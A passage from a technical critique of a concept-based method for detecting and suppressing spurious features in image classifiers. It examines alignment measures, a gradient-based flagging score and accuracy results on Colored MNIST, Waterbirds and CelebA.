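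The difference of means depends as much on the comparison images, which lack the attribute, as on the images that have it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that researchers choose the comparison images rather arbitrarily. "Water" compared with forests gives a different direction from "water" compared with everything else. Schnoor and colleagues also prove that several popular reference vectors point in nearly the same direction. With equal numbers of images in both sets, the vector from the overall mean to the attribute's mean is exactly half the difference of means, and a heavily penalised ridge regression gives almost the same direction. Agreement between these methods therefore does not confirm that the reference is right.

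Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of a reference falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison images. Using four times as many images halves the typical random error but does not correct a poor choice of images.

### The share of background in the top patches

For the second measure, Vitry and colleagues take the patches with the highest coefficients for each concept and calculate what fraction of their pixels belongs to the background. This needs no reference directions, but it does require an outline of every bird, which Waterbirds has. The measure does not work for attributes that have no specific location in the image, such as "Male" or a colour tint.

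The result means little without a base rate. If birds fill 20% of the average picture, randomly chosen patches are about 80% background, so a concept at 85% is hardly different from chance. Researchers should report the same fraction for random patches of the same size. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use a related score, the share of a direction's positive evidence that lies inside the object's outline. It was 16% for ordinary classifiers and 23% for directions trained on outlines. Even these low scores could be above chance if the objects cover only a small part of each picture.

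Background share also doesn't show which background a concept responds to. A concept for sky could score 100% on Waterbirds, although sky appears above both land and water and may not predict the class.

Another weakness is that the measure ignores all patches except the top ones. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets. Every image that strongly activates it shows an animal, so "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect score. "Animal" is too broad, but only the images that leave the neuron inactive, those of bears and monkeys, show this. They tested 18 measures by adding random false labels until each concept had twice as many labels. The share of top images with the label never fell, whereas the correlation over all images fell for 99.9% of the neurons and other units tested.

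Beattie and colleagues report a similar problem in the ADE20K experiment described earlier. On average, 79.5% of the 16 highest-scoring patches for a k-means cluster showed the matching object, compared with 74.8% for a plain sparse autoencoder. Yet k-means did far worse than the autoencoder on average precision, which covers all patches. A concept's top patches can consistently show an attribute even if the concept misses most of the places where that attribute appears.

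### Correlation with attribute labels

The third measure uses every image. Vitry and colleagues count a concept as present if its coefficient is above zero, then compare presence with the attribute label. This gives four counts: true positives (TP, concept and attribute both present), false positives (FP, concept only), false negatives (FN, attribute only) and true negatives (TN, neither). The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is

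MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for perfect disagreement. Suppose 100 images give 40 true positives, 20 false positives, 10 false negatives and 30 true negatives. The numerator is 40 × 30 − 20 × 10 = 1,000. The denominator is √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) ≈ 2,449, so the MCC is 0.41.

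Reducing the coefficient to "present" or "absent" loses information. If a concept has a coefficient of 5 in every image with water and 1 in every image without, the coefficient separates the two groups perfectly, and its ordinary correlation with the label is 1. But the concept counts as present in every image, so the MCC is undefined, and software usually reports it as zero. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that measures using the full range of activations tended to do better than yes-or-no versions at picking out the correct description of a neuron.

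The MCC also penalises narrow concepts. Suppose half of the images show water, and a concept responds only to the 10% of images that show open sea. It never responds to an image without water, but its MCC is only 0.33. A decomposition that splits water into sea, coast and ripples could therefore score badly on every part.

A concept may correlate with the attribute only because both correlate with the class. On the Waterbirds test set, where class and background are unrelated, a pure waterbird concept would have an MCC of zero with the background. On the CelebA test set, hair color and gender are correlated, so a concept present in all blond people and nobody else would have an MCC of −0.26 with "Male", based on the group counts given earlier. Moderate values on CelebA are therefore weak evidence that a concept represents gender.

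Vitry and colleagues take the absolute value, so they would count −0.26 as 0.26. A non-negative coefficient distinguishes presence from absence, so their argument that the sign of an NMF direction has no meaning is not quite right. Ignoring the sign is reasonable when the attribute has two values, since a forest concept also indicates the background. But an auditor looking for a water direction has to check the sign, because the forest concept is not a water direction.

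### Statistical significance and effect size

A correlation can be statistically significant and still too weak to matter. For two yes-or-no variables measured on n images, the usual chi-squared statistic is n × MCC², which must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. The example with 100 images gives 16.7, which is clearly significant. With the 5,794 test images of Waterbirds, an MCC of 0.026 is enough to reach significance, and with CelebA's 19,962 test images, 0.014 is enough.

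Statistical significance is thus very weak evidence of alignment on these datasets. Vitry and colleagues found significant correlations for 79% of the concept-attribute pairs that their method had not flagged on Waterbirds, and 77% on CelebA. The size of the MCC is much more informative, and is best reported next to the score that the class label alone would get.

### Names from people and from software

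The fourth measure is a name for the concept, given by a person, as in CRAFT, or by software. Vitry and colleagues run NOVIC, an image classifier without a fixed list of classes, on a concept's top 100 patches. They use the ten most strongly associated labels as a qualitative summary.

Naming needs no attribute labels, so it is the only one of the four measures available in a real audit, but it is also the least precise. For patches of open water, NOVIC's labels included "wave" and "sea" but also "blue whale". A name based on top patches has the same weakness as background share, since nobody has checked where else the concept is active. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found typical example images less useful for noticing spurious correlations than heatmaps or synthetic images optimised to match a direction.

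Another approach is to compare the image regions where a direction responds with hand-drawn outlines of many known things, and name the direction after the best match. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) does this. A direction can then only be named after something that has already been outlined. A direction that responds to the metal token on an X-ray, for example, would be named after something else or left unnamed.

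Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing a concept's name on images other than those that suggested it. An auditor who has named a concept "water" could label a few hundred new images for water and calculate how well the labels correlate with the concept. This takes far less work than labelling every attribute that might matter.

### Comparison with chance

All four measures need a comparison, such as the scores from a second model trained on data without the spurious correlation and decomposed in the same way. The comparison matters most for simple attributes such as colour, since even a network with random weights produced colour concepts in CRAFT. If the second model scores as high, the alignment comes from the images or the method and is not evidence of a shortcut. The neurons of the two models do not correspond, so each model needs its own reference direction. Researchers who test a method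 on benchmarks can run this control, as Vitry and colleagues did on Colored MNIST, but an auditor with only a frozen model cannot.

Random directions take less compute, but they have to resemble the concept directions. With 2,048 neurons, two random vectors with positive and negative entries nearly always have a cosine within 0.07 of zero. If we make all the entries positive, the expected cosine rises to about 0.64. A concept that has a cosine of 0.6 with a non-negative reference is therefore far above the first baseline but slightly below the second. The activations of randomly chosen patches would be an even fairer baseline, because some neurons are active in almost every image.

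*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) measures whether matched pairs of images that differ in one property, such as the number of objects, differ along the same direction in activation space. The baseline uses random pairs of images from the same data, and the paper leaves out results that do not exceed this baseline in a statistical test.

Researchers usually report the best-aligned of r concepts, which raises the score expected by chance. If each of ten unrelated, independent concepts has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the ten concepts has to pass at 0.5%. Effect sizes need a similar adjustment, which is to compare the best of ten concepts with the best of ten random directions. With 100 images, the absolute MCC of one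 unrelated concept averages about 0.08, but the highest of ten averages about 0.19.

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about importance scores. When one concept matters and the others are irrelevant but noisily estimated, the probability that a standard linear method ranks the relevant concept first falls exponentially with the number of concepts.

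Choosing a direction on one set of images and scoring it on another also removes much of the inflation in the score that comes from picking the best. Beattie and colleagues selected their autoencoders on ADE20K's training images and reported the scores on its validation images. With only one set of images, the correction has to cover every direction tried, which is far more than ten if the researcher also tries several ranks and patch sizes.

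## Results on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA

Vitry and colleagues found concept directions that aligned with colour on Colored MNIST and with the background on Waterbirds, but only weak matches with "Male" on CelebA. The Colored MNIST result is the most convincing because it is the only one for which they also decomposed a network that had no shortcut to learn.

### Networks, settings and audit sets

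The experiments used a different network for each dataset and always decomposed the network's last ReLU layer. The Colored MNIST network is a multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron connects to all neurons in the next layer. The Waterbirds and CelebA networks are ResNets pretrained on other photographs.

| | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Three-layer perceptron | Pretrained ResNet-18 | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
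| Passes through the training data | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 31.2% | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Concepts per class | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Patch width in pixels | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| How they chose these two settings | Sweep, 10 runs | Sweep, 5 runs per class | Copied from Waterbirds |

They repeated the main experiments with ten random seeds. On Colored MNIST, the same kind of network reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% when trained on digits whose colours carried no information, so the biased network's 31.2% is strong evidence that it relied on colour. They trained no such comparison network for Waterbirds, but *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports results for a ResNet-50. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.9% after training on a balanced version of Waterbirds, 73.8% at the usual correlation of 0.95,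 and 38.4% when every bird in training had its typical background.

The audit images came from each dataset's validation split. For Colored MNIST, Vitry and colleagues made three audit sets. One kept the training correlation between digit and colour, one contained every combination equally often, and one paired the digits with different colours from those in training.

For Waterbirds, Vitry and colleagues made only one audit set. They describe it as having the training correlation, but this is doubtful. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) lists 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background in the standard validation split. If Vitry and colleagues used this split unchanged, bird and background were uncorrelated in their audit set. A set of the same size with the training correlation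 would contain only about 13 waterbirds on land and 47 landbirds on water, so an auditor without balanced images might have a harder task.

### Colour on Colored MNIST

Vitry and colleagues varied the number of concepts and the patch size. For each combination, they took the concept best aligned with the colour reference direction and averaged its cosine similarity to that direction over ten classes and ten runs. For biased networks, the average was always at least 0.6, above their threshold of 0.55. It was highest with nine or more concepts and patches of at most eight pixels. They chose eight concepts, just below that range, to balance quality and ease of interpretation. Adding many more concepts helped little, perhaps because NMF then divides the colour between several directions.

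The choice of audit set made little difference unless the rank was low. This is encouraging because an auditor may not know whether the audit images share the training correlation. The audit set still has to include patches that show the colours.

A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so a concept at this level is far from identical to the colour direction. Unrelated non-negative vectors can also score about 0.6, which is why the comparison network is important. Its concepts were also non-negative, but they aligned only weakly with colour, whether or not the audit set was biased. This could partly be because a network that ignores colour may have no clear colour direction to estimate.

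Correlations with the colour labels don't have this problem, because computing them doesn't require a reference direction. In the table, "flagged" pairs consist of a concept that Vitry and colleagues' gradient score marked as spurious and the colour of its class. "Other" pairs are all remaining combinations of a concept and a colour. The last two columns give the average absolute MCC of the statistically significant pairs.

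| Training data | Audit set | Flagged concepts per run | Significant pairs, flagged / other | MCC, flagged | MCC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Biased | 4.9 | 95.9% / 91.9% | 0.418 | 0.261 |
| Biased | Unbiased | 5.7 | 100% / 88.0% | 0.399 | 0.156 |
| Biased | Different colours | 2.7 | 96.3% / 85.6% | 0.479 | 0.140 |
| Unbiased | Biased | 1.4 | – | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 2.1 | 38.1% / 30.5% | 0.038 | 0.043 |

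(The published percentages for the fourth row repeat the digits of the MCC beside them and are probably a misprint.)

The difference between the biased and unbiased networks is large. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so a pair is significant if its MCC exceeds about 0.02, and an average over significant pairs cannot fall below that threshold. The unbiased networks' averages are close to this minimum. Both kinds of network processed coloured digits, so the colour directions in the biased networks must reflect what those networks learned, not just the images.

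The gap between flagged and other pairs is harder to interpret because the other pairs include many mismatches, such as a red concept paired with the label "green". If all ten colours are equally common, even a perfect red concept has an absolute MCC of 0.11 with "green", so a low average for the other pairs is partly due to these mismatches.

The other pairs scored highest, 0.261, when the audit set had the same digit-colour correlation as the training data. Each digit nearly always appears with its associated colour in such a set, so NMF has fewer examples that separate the two, and more of its directions may blend them. The cosine results don't show this effect because they cover only the best-aligned concept.

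The patch galleries are mostly consistent with the quantitative results. Vitry and colleagues report that the names NOVIC gave a class's flagged concepts regularly included the class's colour. The names included "red hot" and "blood" for the digit 0, which was usually red in training, "green" for 1, and "blue" for 2.

Grey, the colour of the digit 9, was the exception, because no run with any audit set produced a flagged concept for it. Yellow, the colour of the digit 3, also never produced one when the audit set paired 3 with red. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network treats grey as a default and encodes it only weakly. For example, it could recognise a grey image by the absence of the other nine colours. NMF can't give an absence its own direction, because its coefficients only measure what is present. A grey concept may also have existed without being flagged. In either case, an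 auditor using this method would have missed one of the ten shortcuts every time.

The flagged concepts would usually have missed other colours as well. Runs on the biased audit set flagged 4.9 concepts on average, so at most about half of the ten colours can have had one in a typical run. The average cosine of 0.6 or more is therefore not a success rate for individual colours.

### Backgrounds on Waterbirds

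On Waterbirds, Vitry and colleagues looked for a concept whose top patches were at least 85% background. They report finding one reliably, with a standard error below 2% in the background share. Patches about 50 pixels wide and ranks of ten or more worked best. They explain that patches of this size are large enough to show a background's structure but small compared with the whole image.

They do not report the background share of randomly chosen patches, which is a serious omission. Izmailov and colleagues note that the bird takes up only a small part of the picture, so this share must be high.

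The score also comes from the concept most dominated by background. A 50×50-pixel patch covers only 5% of a 224×224 image, so many patches contain no bird, and NMF will probably use several of its ten directions for them. At least one concept would then pass the threshold almost automatically. Chance may also explain part of the benefit of a higher rank, since the highest of fifteen scores tends to exceed the highest of five.

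The galleries are more informative because they show which backgrounds the concepts respond to. The table lists the four examples that Vitry and colleagues present, all of which the gradient score flagged.

| Class | Content of the top patches | Some of NOVIC's names | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Dense vegetation | bamboo, fishpole bamboo, damselfly | Commonly |
| Landbird | Autumn leaves | fall, rain tree, black oak | About half of the seeds |
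| Waterbird | Open water | wave, sea, gray whale | Commonly |
| Waterbird | Coastline | coast, beach, breakwater | About a fifth of the seeds |

The first two concepts seem to correspond to the bamboo and broadleaf forests that Sagawa and colleagues used as land backgrounds. Each class also has concepts for its own typical background, which the 85% criterion alone could not show.

The less common concepts pick up parts of birds as well as background. The top patches for autumn leaves included a bird's wing with a leaf-like camouflage pattern, and many of the "coast" patches showed the edge between a bird and the sea. The second mistake is a bigger problem for an auditor, because a direction that responds to the outline of a bird against water also contains information about the bird.

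The flagged concepts, of which there were 4.3 per run, had an average absolute MCC of 0.389 with the background label, compared with 0.154 for the other pairs. Each bird class appears equally often on both backgrounds in the test set, so these correlations cannot come from the bird. They are moderate, since an MCC of 0.389 means the concept's presence accounts for about 15% of the variance in the label.

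Some of the shortfall may come from the MCC's penalty for narrow concepts. For example, a bamboo concept present in exactly half of the land pictures would score only 0.58 with "land".

Of the other pairs, 79% were also significant, and their average MCC is about six times the minimum for significance on this test set. Information about the background is therefore spread over many concepts, with more of it in the flagged ones. Excluding non-significant pairs slightly inflates the average for the other pairs. Counting the excluded pairs as zero gives averages of about 0.38 for the flagged pairs and 0.12 for the others.

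Vitry and colleagues report an average of 0.389 ± 0.175 and say their ± values are standard errors, but ten numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard error that large. The 0.175 is probably the standard deviation between concepts, which would put many flagged concepts between about 0.2 and 0.55. If so, flagged and other pairs differ by around 1.5 standard deviations, which is substantial even though the two groups overlap.

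Cosine similarity would have been a useful additional check. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for directions in image networks, obtains a reference direction for water by comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, which keeps the bird class the same. An average cosine for Waterbirds could then be compared with the one for Colored MNIST, although the two networks are very different.

### The missing control on Waterbirds

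Vitry and colleagues did not run a control on Waterbirds in which they decomposed a network that had no reason to rely on the background. They say Waterbirds is only available in biased form, but Kirichenko and colleagues generated a balanced version by the same procedure as the original. Without this control, a background direction may reflect only that the pictures contain backgrounds, not that the network relies on them.

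NMF works with the encoder's activations, and the last layer only affects which images count as predicted waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues kept the encoder of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds and retrained only its last layer on balanced images, which raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1%. Because the activations did not change, NMF would return the same directions for both networks if it received the same patches and starting values. Yet the retrained network relies much less on the background, so a background direction is not sufficient evidence that a network uses the background.

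Kirichenko and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the reliance on the background lies in the last layer. They tested their three networks on birds with a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 94.7% for the network trained on balanced data, 93.7% for the one trained at a correlation of 0.95, and 94% at a correlation of 1. All three had learned to recognise the birds almost equally well, even though their accuracies on the ordinary test images were very different.

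Pretraining makes the problem worse, because a pretrained network can represent backgrounds before it sees any Waterbirds image. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. A linear classifier could predict both the bird and the background well from its activations. Training the bird classifier on only the 100 neurons that responded most to the bird rather than the background raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%, so some of the discarded neurons had carried harmful background information. Training it on only the first 20 principal components lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%, and they report that the principal components usually contain spurious features.

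Further training on Waterbirds does not seem to change this by much. Izmailov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the background from the activations of many networks, before and after training on Waterbirds, and found no consistent trend. The classifier for one ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds predicted the background with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%.

None of these experiments used NMF, so they don't prove that a balanced network would have a background concept. Vitry and colleagues also used an initial learning rate of 0.1, compared with 0.003 for Izmailov and colleagues, and the larger steps may have overwritten more of what the network learned in pretraining. Still, the Colored MNIST control is a poor substitute for testing such a network, because its small perceptron was trained only on digits and nothing in that training favoured keeping colour information that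 didn't help classify them, whereas a pretrained ResNet has already learned to represent forests and water.

The Waterbirds results are consistent with the original hypothesis that a network relying on an attribute will have a direction for it. An auditor needs to infer the reverse, that a network with a direction for an attribute relies on that attribute, and the Waterbirds alignment scores give little support for this. Suppressing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy, which is better evidence of reliance.

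### Hair, eyes and lips on CelebA

On CelebA, the only numerical evidence is the correlation with the "Male" label. Each run flagged an average of 3.2 concepts, which had an average absolute MCC of 0.163, compared with 0.124 for the other pairs. None exceeded 0.4.

The difference of 0.039 is about half a standard deviation. A rank test gives a p-value of 0.010, but the test treats concepts as independent even though several come from each network.

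Hair colour could account for most of this, since a perfect blond-hair concept would score 0.26, well above the flagged concepts' average. The average therefore does not show that these concepts contain any gender information beyond what hair colour provides.

The galleries contain six examples:

- **Background colour and darkness**, for the class "not blond". NOVIC's names include "black", "maroon" and "blue sky". This concept was uncommon.
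- **Lips and the lower face**, for "not blond". The names include "lip gloss" and "facial hair".
- **Blond hair**, often long, for "blond". This concept was common.
- **Dark hair**, for "not blond".
- **Eyes**, for "not blond". The names include "make up" and "eyeshadow".
- **Foreheads and hairlines**, mostly with dark hair, for "not blond".

The background concept had an MCC of 0.318 with "Male", more than hair colour alone could produce. This looks like a real association between gender and the darkness of the picture, and the network may use it. Vitry and colleagues say the association matches societal stereotypes.

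The hair concepts are harder to accept as spurious, since hair colour defines the class. Vitry and colleagues argue that the "blond" concept captures the shape and length of hair rather than its colour. The patches are not enough to test this, because they all come from images the network classified as blond. In the appendix, Vitry and colleagues say more cautiously that colour and shape occur on the same patches. One could test the claim by comparing the concept's coefficients for short blond hair and long dark hair. If length matters more than colour, the long dark hair should score higher.

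They attribute the weak match to gender being spread over the whole face, which a patch-based decomposition cannot represent with a single direction. Patches may instead show local features that are partly informative, such as eye make-up or hair length. This explanation is plausible and fits Liu and colleagues' observation that the image regions important for "Male" cover the entire face. It would also explain the eye and lip concepts.

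However, Vitry and colleagues did not test this explanation, and several others are possible. They copied the patch size and rank from Waterbirds, where the attribute is local, and report no sweep on CelebA. Patches large enough to contain a whole face might produce a better match. They also mention that the imbalance between blond and non-blond people, about 1 to 6.5, may have contributed.

The network may also represent gender less clearly than expected. Izmailov and colleagues found that gender became harder to predict from the activations of many networks as they trained on CelebA. Vitry and colleagues used a version of CelebA with a stronger correlation between hair colour and gender, so the effect may be smaller in their network.

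The MCC may also understate the match, because it leaves out the size of the coefficient. A lip concept, for example, may be present in almost every face even if lipstick raises its coefficient considerably. Correlating the full coefficients with "Male" would require no new data. CelebA also has labels for lipstick, heavy make-up and receding hairlines, which could be used to check whether the lip, eye and forehead concepts respond to the features that Vitry and colleagues see in them.

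## Finding the spurious direction without attribute labels, and suppressing it

On a benchmark, attribute labels show which concept directions match the background. An auditor with only class labels has ten concepts per class and does not know which ones the network should not be using. Vitry and colleagues rank the concepts using the network's mistakes. A network that relies on backgrounds tends to miss waterbirds without water behind them and to mistake landbirds with water behind them for waterbirds, so they look for concepts whose absence or presence would explain such errors.

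### The gradient score

The class labels in the audit set are enough to find the mistakes. For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the network classifies as a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it classifies as a waterbird. The method goes through five steps for each mistake:

1. Compute the image's activation a and its concept coefficients, using non-negative least squares.
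2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, ∇L(a). The loss is cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
3. Move the activation one step of size d against the gradient, a′ = a − d∇L(a), and make the result non-negative. This makes the correct class more likely. The network's weights stay the same.
4. Compute the coefficients again for a′, with the same concept directions.
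5. Record which concepts switched on or off. A concept is on if its coefficient is above zero.

Let I_k(a) be 1 if concept k is on and 0 if it is off. The score of concept k for the class is

E_FN = average of I_k(a′) − I_k(a) over the false negatives

E_FP = average of I_k(a) − I_k(a′) over the false positives

S_k = ½(E_FN + E_FP)

The score is 1 if correcting the mistakes always adds the concept to false negatives and removes it from false positives. Vitry and colleagues flag every concept that scores above 0.55.

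We can try this on the running example, with bird = (1, 0, 1) and water = (0, 1, 1), where "bird" now stands for the features of a waterbird's body. Suppose the network computes a₂ + a₃ − 3 and answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. One unit of bird adds 1 to the result and one unit of water adds 2, so the network uses both but relies more on water. It gets a waterbird on land, (2, 0, 2), wrong because the result is −1. It also gets a landbird on water, (0, 3, 3), wrong because the result is 3. (The landbird's own features would show up in other neurons, which the example leaves out.)

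The gradient step moves the activation along (0, 1, 1), up for the waterbird and down for the landbird. The table shows a step of three units.

| Mistake | Activation | Coefficients | After the step | New coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | (2, 0, 2) | bird 2, water 0 | (2, 3, 5) | bird 2, water 3 |
| Landbird on water | (0, 3, 3) | bird 0, water 3 | (0, 0, 0) | bird 0, water 0 |

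The water concept becomes active in the false negative and inactive in the false positive, so its score is 1. The bird concept has a score of 0 because it stays active in one image and inactive in the other.

A step of one unit would have left the landbird at (0, 2, 2), with water still on, and the score for water would have been 0.5. The step therefore has to be long. On Colored MNIST, Vitry and colleagues found that the score became more reliable as they lengthened the step, until its reliability levelled off. They used d = 20,000 in all experiments. The levelling off is expected because once a step is long enough to decide which concepts are on, lengthening it further changes nothing.

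### What a score of 0.55 requires

The score should separate spurious concepts from intrinsic ones because intrinsic concepts normally match the image's true class before the step. A waterbird normally has waterbird features even when the network misclassifies it, so the bird concept is already on in a false negative and cannot switch on. In a false positive, the image shows a landbird, which lacks those features, so the concept is already off and cannot switch off.

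To see how strict the threshold is, suppose a long step always switches some concept on when it moves towards the class and off when it moves away. Let f_FN and f_FP be the shares of false negatives and false positives in which the concept was on beforehand. Then E_FN = 1 − f_FN and E_FP = f_FP, which gives

S = ½(1 + f_FP − f_FN).

An intrinsic concept that is on in every false negative and in no false positive scores 0. A concept equally common in both scores 0.5, and one just over 10 percentage points more common in the false positives passes the threshold of 0.55, which is fairly low for a concept that the head uses in this way.

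Intrinsic concepts can also score high. Suppose a network distinguishes 9 from 4 by the closed loop at the top. It will misread a 9 whose loop has a gap and a 4 whose top is closed. Correcting these errors adds the loop to the 9 and removes it from the 4, so the loop concept gets a high score even though it is part of what defines a 9. The method assumes that such errors are rare compared with those caused by a shortcut, which is reasonable for a badly biased network but much less so for a good one.

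The composition of the audit set matters for the same reason. In the test set, the Waterbirds network correctly classified 45.9% of waterbirds on land and 69.1% of all waterbirds, which implies about 92% for waterbirds on water. In the standard validation split, with 133 waterbirds on each background, about 72 of 82 false negatives would be birds on land. If a split of the same size had the training correlation, only about 7 of 27 would be. Water is already present in the other 20, so a pure water concept could not switch on there, and its E_FN would be at most about 0.26. The concept could then pass the threshold only if it switched off in more than 83% of the false positives. Vitry and colleagues say that the method works best with many mistakes, and they recommend targeted stress tests if a network makes few, but on Waterbirds the kind of mistake would matter as much as the number.

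### Validation and false alarms

Vitry and colleagues first checked that real networks behave like the example. For one Waterbirds network, they plotted the coefficients of a sea concept and a bird concept before and after the step. The sea coefficient consistently rose in false negatives and fell in false positives, while the bird coefficient changed much less.

They then compared the scores of many concepts with the known attributes. On Waterbirds, concepts scoring above 0.55 had top patches that were on average more than 80% background. This is slightly below the 85% that they require of an aligned concept, and the average for random patches may not be much lower. The Colored MNIST results support a higher threshold, because the concepts all had a cosine above 0.4 with the colour direction only at scores of about 0.7 or more. At those scores, the average cosine was above 0.55. At lower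 scores, some concepts matched colour well and others hardly at all.

This comparison used bird outlines and colour labels, and so did the choice of patch size and rank. The method therefore works without attribute labels only for someone who reuses the published settings. Vitry and colleagues reused them on CelebA, which makes that test the most realistic of their three.

Ideally, the method would flag nothing in the unbiased Colored MNIST networks. It flagged an average of 1.4 concepts per network with a biased audit set and 2.1 with an unbiased one, or 2–3% of the 80 concepts (eight for each of ten digits). The flagged concepts had almost no correlation with colour, and Vitry and colleagues conclude that the method does not find bias where none exists.

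This conclusion holds for colour but is too generous in general, because an auditor does not know to check colour and would see one or two flagged concepts even in a network with no colour shortcut. The number of flagged concepts does not reliably show whether a network is biased either, since biased networks had only 2.7 on average when the audit set paired digits with different colours. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would have removed every false alarm in the unbiased networks but also missed some real shortcuts. Vitry and colleagues do not report how many it would have missed.

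Some false alarms probably arise by chance, because the unbiased networks were about 96% accurate and so made few errors for each digit. With 20 false negatives and 20 false positives, for example, a single image changes f_FN or f_FP by five percentage points, so a difference of three images exceeds the 10-point margin.

### Subtracting the flagged concepts

If the network relies on a flagged concept, removing that concept from the activations should change the network's predictions and improve them most on images that break the training correlation. Vitry and colleagues test this with a procedure based on P-ClArC, an earlier method that removes a known artefact's direction from the activations.

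NMF has produced a separate bank of concepts for each class, but the class of a new image is unknown. They therefore merge the banks into one and group directions whose cosine similarity is above 0.95. For Waterbirds and CelebA, the merged bank has at most 20 concepts. For a new activation a, they compute the coefficients u_k over the merged bank, subtract every flagged concept, and restore the original length:

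a_sup = a − Σ u_k w_k, summed over the flagged concepts

a_new = a_sup × ‖a‖ / ‖a_sup‖

The head then classifies a_new. The residual stays in the activation, so any background information the concepts don't capture still reaches the head.

The waterbird on water, (2, 1, 3), contains two units of bird and one of water. Subtracting the water gives (2, 0, 2). This reduces the length from 3.74 to 2.83, so rescaling to the original length multiplies each number by 1.32 and gives about (2.65, 0, 2.65).

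The rule from earlier, a₂ + a₃ − 3, classified this bird correctly with a result of 1. Subtraction lowers the result to −1 and rescaling raises it only to −0.35, so the network now misclassifies the bird. The constant −3 suited activations that usually included water, and suppression does not adjust it. Removing water also doesn't help the waterbird on land, which had none. To help that bird, the method has to remove concepts that push the prediction toward landbird, such as a forest concept flagged for the landbird class, so it subtracts the flagged concepts of all classes from every image.

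Suppression also removes part of the bird if the flagged direction is mixed. In the earlier example of two exact factorisations, the activation (2, 2, 4) contained two units each of bird and water, and NMF could describe it as half of (3, 1, 4) plus half of (1, 3, 4). Suppose the method flags (1, 3, 4), which is mostly water. Subtracting half of it leaves

(2, 2, 4) − 0.5 × (1, 3, 4) = (1.5, 0.5, 2),

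which is 1.5 units of bird and 0.5 of water. A quarter of the evidence for the bird has gone and a quarter of the water remains. Merging the banks can hide this problem. The cosine between (1, 3, 4) and pure water is 0.97, so the method would treat the two directions as one concept.

### Accuracy after suppression

As a control, Vitry and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts from each network. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The ± values are again probably standard deviations, not standard errors.

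| Network | Audit set | Untreated | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Validation images | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA | Validation images | 43.4 ± 2.5 | 53.8 ± 4.1 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |
| Colored MNIST, biased | Training correlation | 31.2 ± 5.1 | 23.0 ± 12.5 | 11.1 ± 9.5 |
| Colored MNIST, biased | Unbiased | 31.2 ± 5.1 | 15.0 ± 12.8 | 4.6 ± 7.0 |
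| Colored MNIST, biased | Different colours | 31.2 ± 5.1 | 30.4 ± 7.1 | 19.1 ± 10.4 |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased | Biased | 88.3 ± 1.3 | 82.4 ± 8.1 | 79.3 ± 10.4 |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased | Unbiased | 88.3 ± 1.3 | 75.5 ± 20.2 | 81.5 ± 5.8 |

The 17.9-point gain on Waterbirds is large, and removing random concepts produced no comparable gain. Overall accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%, but removing random concepts raised it to 84.8%, which suggests that much of that improvement depends little on which concepts are removed.

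The reported averages imply that accuracy on waterbirds on water barely changed, from about 92% to 91%, while accuracy on landbirds rose from about 86% to 89%. Suppression seems to have removed something that caused errors on both classes. Simply making the network predict "waterbird" more often would have lowered its accuracy on landbirds.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 10.4 points, which means the model classified about 19 more of the 180 blond men in the test set correctly. Vitry and colleagues say the random control is consistent with an effect specific to the flagged concepts, but the control is too noisy to be strong evidence of this. If its results are roughly normally distributed, about a third of random removals would do at least as well as the flagged concepts did on average.

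There is also a simpler explanation for the gain. The reported accuracies and test group sizes are enough to calculate how often the network answered "blond".

| People in the picture | "Blond" before | "Blond" after | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 43.4% | 53.8% | × 1.5 |
| Blond women | 84.1% | 88.8% | × 1.5 |
| Not blond | 2.5% | 3.8% | × 1.5 |

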